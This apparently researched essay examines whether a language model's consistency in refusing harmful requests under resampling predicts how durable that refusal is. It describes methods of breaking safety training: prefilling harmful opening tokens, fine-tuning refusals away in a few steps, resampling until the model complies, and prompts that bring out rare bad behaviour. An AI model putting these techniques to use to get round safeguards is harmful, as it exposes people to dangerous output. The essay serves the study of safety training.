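# What the Consistency of a Trained Behavior under Resampling Reveals about Its Depth

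## Sampling, trained behaviors and three meanings of depth

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by drawing at random from those probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time. The differences are usually harmless, but the randomness also affects behaviors that developers train into models, such as refusing to help someone build a weapon. The probability that a model trained this way will refuse such a request is rarely exactly one.

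Suppose a tester sends a model the same harmful request in twenty new conversations, and the model refuses eighteen times and complies twice. The tester's best estimate of the failure probability for this request, the chance that one sampled answer departs from the trained behavior, is 10%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 30%. It is much less clear what the two failures reveal about the training. Training may have changed the model only superficially, leaving it otherwise ready to comply, so that a little more training of another kind would remove the refusals. Or the model's refusals may in general be hard to remove, and this request may lie near the border of what the developers wanted it to refuse. If the model had refused all twenty times, there would be a similar doubt about how easily further training could remove the refusals.

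Resampling means giving a model the same request many times and drawing a fresh answer each time. Anyone who can send messages to a model can do it, without seeing its internals or paying to retrain it. It would be convenient if the number of answers showing a behavior also measured how deeply training had instilled that behavior.

### How a model draws an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding method then picks one token, as *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) describes. The program appends that token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the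 product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the text before it.

The simplest decoding method always takes the most probable token. This is greedy decoding. Most chat systems draw at random instead, and temperature, a number written T, controls how random the draw is. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the usual definition: divide every score by T before applying softmax. That amounts to raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling so that the total is one again:

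new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Below 1, probability shifts toward the more likely tokens. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which is therefore also called "temperature zero". Above 1, the probabilities flatten, so unlikely tokens are drawn more often.

In theory, greedy decoding (temperature 0) gives the same answer every time, but on real servers it often doesn't. Anthropic's *migration guide* for its model Claude Opus 5 warns that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab that a server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes with the load. A different batch size can slightly change the rounding in the arithmetic, and when two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to change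 which one is chosen.

Most systems also truncate the distribution. At any step, tens of thousands of tokens are each very improbable, but their combined probability is high enough that a long answer will include some of them. Holtzman and colleagues blamed this tail for the incoherence of plain random sampling. Their remedy, top-p (or nucleus) sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets every other token's probability to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as a widely used default for p.

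That zero can mislead a tester who is counting failures. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) warns that top-p can cut a word with a probability as high as 1 − p because other words already account for p of the probability. After "My name", for example, GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at p = 0.95 removes every other continuation, including good ones. Similarly, if a model opens a refusal with probability 0.96 and a compliant answer with probability 0.04, a tester sampling at p = 0.95 could draw a million answers and never see the compliant one, although without truncation it would appear once in 25 attempts on average.

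Raising the temperature may bring the 4% option back, depending on whether the sampler applies temperature before or after truncation. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes a sampler that first picks the set of tokens from the model's own probabilities and then applies temperature within that set, so a token outside the set can't be sampled at any temperature. If the software applies temperature first, the 4% option grows to about 17% at T = 2 and survives truncation. A report of zero failures therefore means little unless it includes the truncation settings.

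Outsiders often cannot choose these settings on the newest commercial models. From Claude Opus 4.7 onward, Anthropic's Opus models return an error when a developer sets temperature or top-p to anything but the default, and Anthropic tells developers to omit both in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. A user's table in the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows a similar restriction for most of OpenAI's reasoning models up to the GPT-5 series. Outside researchers can still resample such models at the default setting, but to vary the temperature they generally need open-weight models, which anyone can download and run but which tend to be smaller.

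### How training produces a refusal

A model that has only learned to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two versions of Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta. The raw version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the version Meta had trained for safety gave none.

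Developers train behaviors into a model with a mixture of methods. Supervised training uses example requests paired with the answers the model should give, including refusals, and raises the probability of those answers token by token. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring model (often built from such comparisons) rates them, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. All three methods shift probabilities rather than install a rule that the model looks up. They do little to make a very rare failure impossible, because an answer that the model almost never writes during reinforcement learning almost never receives a penalty.

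Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a general model to their own work, and it is also the standard way to attack an open-weight model's safety training. In its usual form it adjusts the model to make this quantity small, averaged over the examples:

loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, y is the answer in the example, and yₜ is the t-th token of y. The loss is large wherever the model assigns a low probability to the example's next token. If the examples answer harmful requests helpfully, the loss is largest at the tokens where the model would have refused, and fine-tuning changes the probabilities there most. The original refusal training changed the same probabilities in the opposite direction.

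Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to culture a dangerous virus. A model that refuses to explain the procedure may still contain that knowledge, so refusal alone doesn't show that unlearning succeeded. When testers resample an unlearned model, they look for correct answers, which count as failures.

### What temperature does to a refusal

The temperature formula is simple when there are exactly two options. If a model refuses with probability r and complies with probability 1 − r, its refusal log-odds are ln(r / (1 − r)). Sampling at temperature T raises both probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1. The rescaling cancels out of the ratio, so the log-odds at temperature T are the original log-odds divided by T.

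A model that complies with a request once in a thousand samples at T = 1 has refusal log-odds of ln(999), or about 6.9.

| Temperature | Refusal log-odds | Chance of complying | Roughly one answer in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9.9 | 0.005% | 19,000 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 4.6 | 1% | 100 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3% | 33 |

The training is the same in every row, but a tester who drew a hundred answers at T = 0.7 would almost certainly see no failures, while one who drew a hundred at T = 2 would expect about three. If the formula held exactly, testing at several temperatures would reveal nothing new about the model, because a single number determines the whole table. Testing at T = 2 would still save a lot of work, because failures are common enough to count there, and the tester could double the log-odds to get the rate at T = 1.

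Log-odds also help in comparing behaviors that nearly always hold. Refusal rates of 90%, 99% and 99.9% get closer together as percentages, but their log-odds of 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9 are about equally far apart.

Real answers follow the formula only roughly, partly because even the first token has more than two options. Suppose that at T = 1 a model opens with a stock refusal word 90% of the time and with each of ten compliant openings 1% of the time. If we treat this as a two-way choice, the formula predicts that compliance rises from 10% at T = 1 to 25% at T = 2. It actually rises to 51%, because the higher temperature raises each of the ten small probabilities separately. At T = 0.5, the formula predicts 1.2% compliance, but the actual figure is about 0.1%. How fast a refusal weakens with temperature therefore depends partly on how many ways there are to comply.

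Sampling at temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales, ignoring what may follow that token. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that this differs from raising the probabilities of whole answers to the same power. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a small example in which every answer consists of two tokens, each either a or b. The first token is a with probability 0.6. After a, the second token is a with probability 0.9; after b, the two are equally likely. At T = 1/2, ordinary sampling gives answers that start with b a total probability of 0.308. Squaring the probabilities of the four complete answers and rescaling gives 0.213. The second figure is lower because the answers that start with b split their probability evenly, so neither is very probable. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*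 (2026) states the general pattern that sharpening whole answers favors openings with more predictable continuations, which token-by-token temperature cannot take into account.

In the same toy case, the two-way formula is wrong if only the answer aa counts as a refusal. The probability of aa is 0.54 at T = 1, and the formula predicts 0.58 at T = 1/2. Actual sampling gives 0.68, because lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution for each token separately.

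At high temperatures, an answer can also stop making sense. Garbled text neither refuses nor helps, so it doesn't fit a count with only those two categories. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open-weight models at temperatures from 0 to 1 and found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at T = 1, where the formula predicts the highest. Larsen suggests that the answers at higher temperatures may have been less coherent and so failed to engage with the request. For all these reasons, a failure probability applies only to the temperature at which it was measured, and converting it to another temperature gives at best a rough estimate.

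### Many attempts at one request

A user who receives a refusal can simply ask again. If p is the failure probability for one request at fixed settings, and each attempt is a fresh, independent draw, then all k attempts hold with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one failure, or success within k attempts from an attacker's point of view, is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For the model in the table, a hundred attempts give a chance of 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%, at T = 1 and more than 95% at T = 2.

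The p in this formula must be the failure rate for a single request. Suppose a model never complies with half of the requests in a test and complies 20% of the time with the other half. Its average failure rate is 10%, and putting 10% into the formula gives an 88% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts. The true chance for a randomly chosen request is 49%, because twenty attempts nearly always succeed on the requests the model sometimes complies with and never succeed on the rest. An average over many requests can't show whether a model fails occasionally on all of them or often on a few, which would be different findings about its training.

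### The same decision in other words

Two refusals can have almost no words in common, so we distinguish two kinds of consistency. Decision consistency is how often repeated answers to the same request have the same outcome, such as a refusal. Wording consistency is how much the answers' wording overlaps, regardless of outcome.

Larsen's experiment shows that a model's wording can vary much more than its behavior. Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, and Qwen 2.5 7B, from Alibaba, each answered 876 harmful requests five times at temperature zero. All five answers were identical for 73.4% of requests with Llama, but for only 17.6% with Qwen. The label for what the answer did (refuse, comply in part, or comply fully) changed for just 5.1% of requests with Llama and 9.2% with Qwen.

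Some of those changes came from the labeling. To label thousands of answers, researchers use a judge, which is a model or program, and judges are inconsistent too. Qwen gave five identical answers to 154 requests, and Larsen's judge, the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels to the identical answers for 9 of those requests. Errors of that size hardly matter for a model that fails one time in ten, but they could outnumber the real failures of a model that fails one time in a thousand.

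Raising the temperature also changes the wording of a refusal more readily than it changes whether the model refuses. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that, on one benchmark of harmful requests, Qwen 2.5 7B began 87 of its 91 refusals under greedy decoding with "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2, on requests the model had refused under greedy decoding, 43% of samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those still refused in other words. A program that detects refusals by looking for stock phrases can easily count such answers as failures to refuse.

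Decision consistency also doesn't measure whether the behavior is good. Larsen scores it as the share of answers with the most common label, so the model that refused eighteen times out of twenty scores 0.9, and so would a model that complied eighteen times and refused twice. The two models differ in their failure probability.

### Three meanings of depth

When people call a trained behavior deep or shallow, they may have any of three properties in mind.

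Token depth is how far into an answer training has changed the model's probabilities. Qi and colleagues measured it on harmful answers by comparing, at each position, the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of the raw model it came from. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. For both the Llama and the Gemma models in the study, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. A behavior with little token depth depends on how the answer begins. When Qi and colleagues started the answer with the first few tokens of a harmful reply, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

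Input breadth is how well a behavior holds when the request is reworded or set in another context, such as another language or a piece of fiction. Resampling keeps the request fixed, so it doesn't measure input breadth directly. A model could refuse a request in all of 1,000 samples and still comply with a paraphrase on the first attempt.

Durability is the amount of additional training a behavior can survive. Measuring it requires fine-tuning the model and counting how many examples or training steps it takes before the behavior breaks down. Even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken refusals. For an open-weight model, durability is the property that most directly affects safety, because the developer can't control what others train the model on after release.

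These properties may go together. Qi and colleagues argue that small token depth is one reason refusals give way so quickly under fine-tuning. But the definitions don't require the properties to coincide, and a refusal could in principle reach far into every answer and still disappear after brief training. Resampling measures how likely a behavior is to fail for one wording of one request, at one temperature, in the current model, which is none of the three properties. It is an open question whether that probability predicts token depth, input breadth or durability, and above all whether a behavior that almost never fails under resampling would also be hard to remove by further training.

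## The case that consistency measures depth

Consistency should predict durability, the argument goes, because training raises the log-odds of refusal, and anyone who wants to remove the refusal has to lower those same log-odds. A tester who estimates the log-odds by counting failures has then also estimated how much work the removal will take.

### How reward training shifts the odds

In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the goal as making this quantity as large as possible:

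Σ p(y) R(y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving the answer y, p(y) is the probability after training, R(y) is the reward for that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

The penalty is the average, over answers from the new model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. Without the penalty, the best solution puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the model then repeats a single sentence.

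At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so the derivative with respect to p(y) must equal the same constant for every answer. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the short calculation. Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Now suppose that every refusal earns one reward and every compliant answer earns a lower one. Training then multiplies the odds of refusing by a fixed factor, and in logarithms

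new refusal log-odds = old refusal log-odds + (reward gap)/β

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) works out this case for rewards of 1 and 0. If the raw model refuses a request 15% of the time, its log-odds of refusing are −1.7. Raising the refusal rate to 99.9% means raising the log-odds to 6.9, which requires a reward gap of 8.6 times β. Doubling that gap would bring failures below one in five million. No finite gap brings failures to zero, because the formula only multiplies the starting probabilities. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a corollary that if the starting model gives every option some probability, the optimum does too.

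Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. In the example, training supplied 8.6 units of evidence for refusing. A second round of training that rewards compliance would need 6.9 units to bring the model back to even odds and 8.6 to restore the original 15% refusal rate. On this reading, the log-odds reflect how much evidence training supplied, and therefore how much opposing evidence it would take to reverse the behavior.

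Consistency gives the exact size of the shift made by training only if the model's starting point is also known. A request that the raw model already refused 90% of the time needs a log-odds shift of only 4.7 to reach 99.9%, and resampling the finished model can't distinguish it from the request that needed 8.6. Real training may also stop well short of the optimum. Dymetman points out that a given model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, that gradient methods may not find the best one it can represent, and that some recent methods drop the penalty altogether. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the penalty only opposes a pressure toward collapse that reward maximization itself creates.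 Without the penalty, the log-odds would depend on how long training ran as well as on the rewards. A longer or harder push would still tend to raise them, but the formula would no longer give the size of the push.

The argument also depends on how we measure the change from training. In the 15% example, going from 99% to 99.9% refusals adds 2.3 to the log-odds, a large step. But the KL divergence from the starting model rises only from 1.82 to 1.89, and Dymetman's formula caps it at 1.90 however rare failures become. By that measure, training away the last failures barely changes the model, and one might expect that bringing them back would also take very little change. Anyone who holds that consistency measures depth therefore needs a reason to think that the difficulty of removing a behavior follows log-odds instead.

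### The cost of removal in a one-number model

The reason comes from the fine-tuning loss. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes the model on a compliant answer to a request it refuses. The loss splits into two parts, one for complying at all and one for giving this particular answer rather than another compliant one. Keep only the first part, and describe the model by a single number z, its refusal log-odds. The probability of refusing is r = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and

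loss = −ln(1 − r) = ln(1 + e^z)

The derivative of this loss with respect to z is r itself. While the model almost always refuses, r is close to 1, so each step of gradient descent lowers z by nearly the same amount. The number of steps needed to reach even odds is therefore roughly proportional to z, plus a small constant for the slower progress near the end. With a step size of 0.1:

| Starting failure probability | Refusal log-odds | Steps to even odds |
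|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.2 | 31 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 56 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 79 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 148 |

In this model, durability increases with consistency, but very slowly. A refusal that fails a thousand times less often is only about twice as hard to remove.

Training the refusal in takes far more steps than removing it. When the training examples are refusals, the derivative is 1 − r, which approaches zero as the model refuses more consistently. Going from even odds to one failure in a thousand takes about 10,000 steps of the same size, and reaching one in a million takes about 10 million. A developer who trained a thousand times longer would only double the number of steps an attacker needs to remove the refusal. Even if the view is right, near-perfect consistency would be weak protection against someone who can fine-tune the model.

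Fine-tuning, however, changes z only indirectly, by changing the model's weights. To a first approximation, one step on a request lowers its z by the step size, times r, times the squared length of the gradient of z with respect to the weights. Two refusals with equal log-odds therefore take the same amount of fine-tuning to remove only if their log-odds are equally sensitive to the weights. The argument is weakest here, because resampling does not measure that sensitivity.

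Some evidence suggests that refusals at least change together during training. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines a refusal margin, the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. It shows that a small training step on other examples changes this margin according to how well the gradients line up. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from different harmful requests paired with refusals were similar to one another and concentrated in a few directions. If compliance training acts along the same directions, a single number may describe many refusals reasonably well.

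*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that fits the claim that the push is proportional to r. The researchers rewrote 100 harmless instructions in four increasingly alarming ways, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in the four resulting sets. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set, always with the original helpful answers. A judge scored the harmfulness of each model's responses to 520 harmful requests that were not in the training data, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score was 1.01 before fine-tuning and 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 after fine-tuning on the four sets, so the model's other refusals weakened more when it had refused more of the training examples. But each set had only one training run, and the experiment varied how strongly the model refused the training examples, whereas a test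 of durability would vary how strongly it refused the harmful requests.

The same researchers also found a case where the refusal rate alone was not enough to predict the effect of fine-tuning. Adding four alarming keywords at the end of harmless instructions made the model refuse 94% of them, and scattering the same keywords through the text made it refuse 91%. After fine-tuning on helpful answers, the model with keywords at the end answered 5% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, and the model with scattered keywords answered 69%. Wang and colleagues argue that the first model could learn to ignore keywords in a predictable place. Training can evidently lower z on the requests it uses while barely changing z on others.

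Reading the probability of a stock refusal from the model would be a quicker way to estimate z than resampling, but Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found that the log-probability of "I can't" was very low even for prompts that Llama 3.2 3B refused. Their fitted cutoff between refusing and complying was near −28, a probability below one in a trillion. Counting the decisions in sampled answers avoids this problem because it includes refusals in any wording.

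Measurements taken only before and after an attack don't show whether refusals took longer to decline in models that initially refused more. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning cut five models' probability of opening with a refusal from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. The one-number model also predicts that different starting points end up close together, because the push fades once refusals are rare.

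### Bringing out a rare behavior with a prompt

A theorem about prompts has the same logarithmic form. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions, a suitable prompt can bring out any behavior to which the model gives a nonzero probability, however small. They score each sentence from −1 (bad) to 1 (good) and make two main assumptions:

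- The model's probabilities for whole texts are a mixture, αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part. The weight α is above zero, and the average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative number γ whatever prompt comes before.
- The two parts remain distinguishable. After any number of sentences drawn from P₋, the KL divergence between the two parts' predictions for the next sentence is on average greater than a fixed number d. (Wolf and colleagues write β for d.)

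Then for any small ε there is a prompt of

(1/d) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the whole model's average score falls below γ + ε. The prompt consists of text that P₋ is much more likely to write than P₊. Each sentence is evidence that the bad part is producing the text, and on average it multiplies the odds in favor of that part by more than e^d. With d = 5 and ε = 0.1, a bad part with a weight of one in a thousand takes about two sentences to bring out, and one with a weight of one in a million takes three or four. Choosing the best-behaved of n sampled answers helps just as little, since it adds only (ln n)/d sentences to the required prompt.

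Wolf and colleagues tried the construction on Llama 2 13B chat. Since nobody knows how to extract P₋ from a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to show the bad behavior and prompted the chat model with sentences from that copy. The chat model began behaving badly after a few sentences, close to the three they estimated from the fitted values of α and d.

This partly supports the view that consistency measures depth. Making the bad part rarer makes the model harder to subvert, at the same logarithmic rate as in the fine-tuning model. But if its assumptions hold, the theorem also rules out treating any nonzero failure probability as safe.

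Those assumptions are demanding. Any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, but the theorem requires a worse part that stays bad after every prompt. A model without such a part might still comply once in a thousand answers because of an unlucky first token, so α is not the failure probability that resampling measures. If the two parts become harder to tell apart as the text grows, the required prompt can be much longer than the formula gives. The theorem also applies only to the next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee a long harmful answer.

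A further difficulty is that training may also change d. Wolf and colleagues estimated that d was about five times as large in the chat version of Llama as in the pretrained model. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish. If training doubled ln(1/α) and multiplied d by five, the model would fail far less often under resampling, yet a shorter prompt would be enough to subvert it. In any case, the theorem assumes fixed weights, so it applies to input breadth but doesn't settle the question of durability.

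### Forecasting what a model will forget

Work outside safety research has tested more directly whether a model's margin on an example predicts how well the model retains that example through training. The margin is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer.

In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected a language model's errors one at a time, with a few dozen training steps each, and recorded which previously correct answers turned wrong. In one case, a correction about research methods made the model wrongly decide that two questions about losing weight were not duplicates. Before the update, the model had scored "duplicates" only 0.07 higher than "not". The correction lowered both scores, but it lowered "duplicates" by 0.14 more, which flipped the answer. The same change would not have flipped the answer if "duplicates" had started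 with a lead of 1.

Margins were less useful as a general forecast. Jin and Ren built a forecaster that started from the model's original scores, predicted how much of the change would carry over from the corrected example, and checked whether the top answer would flip. They compared it with a simple rule that flags any example the model had often forgotten in earlier runs. On F1, an accuracy measure on which 100 is perfect, the forecaster scored 57 and the rule 56 for the model BART0. For FLAN-T5, the forecaster scored 41 and the rule 48. A method that compared the model's internal representations of the two examples, without using margins, beat both, scoring 67 for BART0 and 52 for FLAN-T5. Knowing how close an answer is to flipping doesn't help much without knowing how much a particular update will change the scores.

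Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tested the idea behind the one-number model almost directly. They reasoned that a model with a strong preference for its answers might need a larger update to lose them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each of 21 multiple-choice tasks, then trained it further on random answers. Its confidence in the correct answers beforehand partly predicted which tasks it would forget, but did not predict which examples it would forget within a task. The order of learning was a slightly better predictor, as the examples the model learned first tended to be the last it forgot.

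This suggests that, in resampling, a failure probability averaged over a whole kind of behavior may give some information about durability even if a ranking of single requests does not. The evidence is indirect because it involves quiz questions rather than refusals, and random answers rather than an attacker's carefully chosen examples.

### What the view predicts

The cleanest test would save copies of one model at several points during its safety training, resample each copy, and then fine-tune all of them on the same compliant answers. The number of steps needed to reach even odds should increase linearly with the starting log-odds. Copies that fail one time in ten, in a hundred and in a thousand should be about equally spaced, and a copy that fails one time in a million should last about twice as long as one that fails one time in a thousand. Speed alone is not enough to test the theoretical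 model, because the theory doesn't specify the size of a step. Qi and colleagues removed refusals in six steps, which would be compatible with it if each step was large. Comparisons across different language models are harder to interpret for the same reason.

The view also predicts that during fine-tuning, the failure probability will grow by a nearly constant factor with each step as long as refusals are likely. In the example that takes 79 steps, failures would rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred after 23 steps, while greedy decoding would still produce a refusal for more than another 50 steps. Regular resampling should therefore show that a refusal is weakening long before the model's most probable answer changes.

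The riskiest prediction is that equally consistent refusals are equally durable, however the model learned them. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model to the same log-odds of refusing the same requests, for example one with supervised training on refusals and the other with reward training. If the same fine-tuning then removed the refusals from one copy in a tenth of the steps it needed for the other, consistency could not be what determines durability.

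## The case that consistency and depth come apart

When a model refuses a request in nearly every sample, training may have changed how it handles the request throughout, or it may have changed only the first few words of the answer, with the rest following from them. Counting refusals can't distinguish these two cases. Qi and colleagues gave the best-known evidence for the second in June 2024, using Llama 2 and Gemma models that are now old and small. Researchers have since found much the same pattern in newer models.

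### Refusals that depend on their opening words

Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B, began its answers to the 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Google's Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To test how much these openings matter, Qi and colleagues made the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, begin their answers with a refusal phrase. Base Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and base Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, and a model learns this from ordinary text before any safety training.

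Safety training can therefore take a shortcut. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening)

Pushing the first factor toward zero does the same to the product, even if the second factor stays close to one. Training seems mostly to lower the first factor, since the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the safety-trained and raw models is largest over the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example answers don't write refusals that start halfway through a harmful reply. Reinforcement learning rarely corrects the later tokens either, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for supervised and preference training. Because the raw model already tends to continue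 an answer the way it began, the training signal at late positions is weak, and the probabilities there stay close to the raw model's.

The second factor was large in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and this rose to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

Suppose two models each give a harmful answer once in a thousand samples. In the first, a harmful opening leads to a harmful answer 57% of the time, so the model must produce a harmful opening about once in 570 samples. In the second, the figure is 4.5%, so harmful openings occur about once in 45 samples. Fine-tuning that changed only the opening could raise the rate of harmful answers to 57% in the first model but only to 4.5% in the second. A tester who only counts harmful answers would miss this difference, but one who reads the samples might notice it, because the second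 model would often begin to comply and then stop.

Token depth is still small in models newer than those on which researchers first measured it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested several families of models on a standard set of harmful requests. Refusal rates fell from about 100% to below 10% once the response already contained 25 tokens of a harmful answer, including for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens. The test checked only for stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so it would miss refusals that came later or used other words.

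### Six steps of fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The table converts their results to the log-odds of a harmful answer, which are the refusal log-odds with the sign reversed if we count every harmless answer as a refusal.

| Fine-tuning steps | Harmful answers | Log-odds of a harmful answer | One-number model |
|---|---|---|---|
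| 0 | 1.5% | −4.2 | (starting point) |
| 2 | 22.4% | −1.2 | (fitted) |
| 4 | 76.4% | 1.2 | 68% |
| 6 | 87.9% | 2.0 | 83% |

In the one-number model, each step lowers the refusal log-odds in proportion to the current refusal rate, so only the step size needs fitting. A step size that matches the first two steps predicts the next two results to within about nine percentage points. As the model predicts, the log-odds fell less when few refusals were left to remove. They fell by 2.9 and 2.4 over the first two pairs of steps and by 0.8 over the last pair.

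That support is weaker than it looks because the rates are averages over 330 requests. If the response to each request flipped abruptly, but some flipped earlier than others, the average would still climb gradually. The sampling settings make abrupt flips more likely. The researchers used a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.6, which excludes every alternative to an opening token with at least 60% of the probability. The rates may therefore mostly reflect how many requests no longer had a clear majority of the probability on refusing. The judge also scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The researchers trained with the AdamW optimizer, which rescales each gradient by its recent size, so its steps need not shrink with the refusal rate as they do in the one-number model.

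The experiment is more informative about where fine-tuning acts. The loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens, and after a few steps the model's probabilities had also changed most there.

### Sensitivity to the weights

The one-number model leaves out how sensitive the refusal log-odds z are to the model's weights. Write ∇z for the gradient of z, the list of how fast z changes with each weight. If someone fine-tunes on a compliant answer to request a, which the model refuses with probability r(a), one step of size η changes the log-odds of request b (which may be a itself) by about

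Δz(b) ≈ −η · r(a) · (∇z(a) · ∇z(b))

The dot product in parentheses is the missing factor, the sensitivity. It is large when both gradients are long and point the same way. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) derives an exact version of the formula for the log-probability of any text, adding a term for curvature, which is how much the gradient changes during the step. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies a related formula, which Ren and Sutherland published in 2024, to the first token of an answer.

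The effect on removal cost can be very large. With a step size of 0.1 and a sensitivity that stays constant:

| Starting failure probability | Sensitivity | Steps to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 31 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 79 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 15 |

The refusal that fails once in a million samples disappears in half as many steps as the one that fails once in ten. The number of steps needed to remove a refusal grows only with the logarithm of its consistency, so a modest difference in sensitivity outweighs a much larger difference in failure rate. A refusal with a sensitivity of 10 would have to fail only about once in ten trillion samples to last 31 steps.

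Real models do seem to differ in this way. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave two copies of Llama 3.1 8B extra refusal training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Neither copy then gave a harmful answer to any of 330 instructions. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the first gave harmful answers to 85.7% of those instructions and the second to 59.6%. Meta's own release went from 6.2% to 75.4% after the same fine-tuning. The copy trained on 256 extra examples therefore ended up worse than Meta's release, although it had started out better.

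The two retrained copies may not have been equally consistent to begin with. Zero harmful answers out of 330 shows only that the average failure rate is probably below 0.9%, and the log-odds of failure can vary widely below that rate. For example, Wang and colleagues compared 658 harmless requests with more alarming versions of the same requests. They detected no refusals of the alarming versions, yet a fixed refusal sentence was typically about ten million times more probable for these than for the originals.

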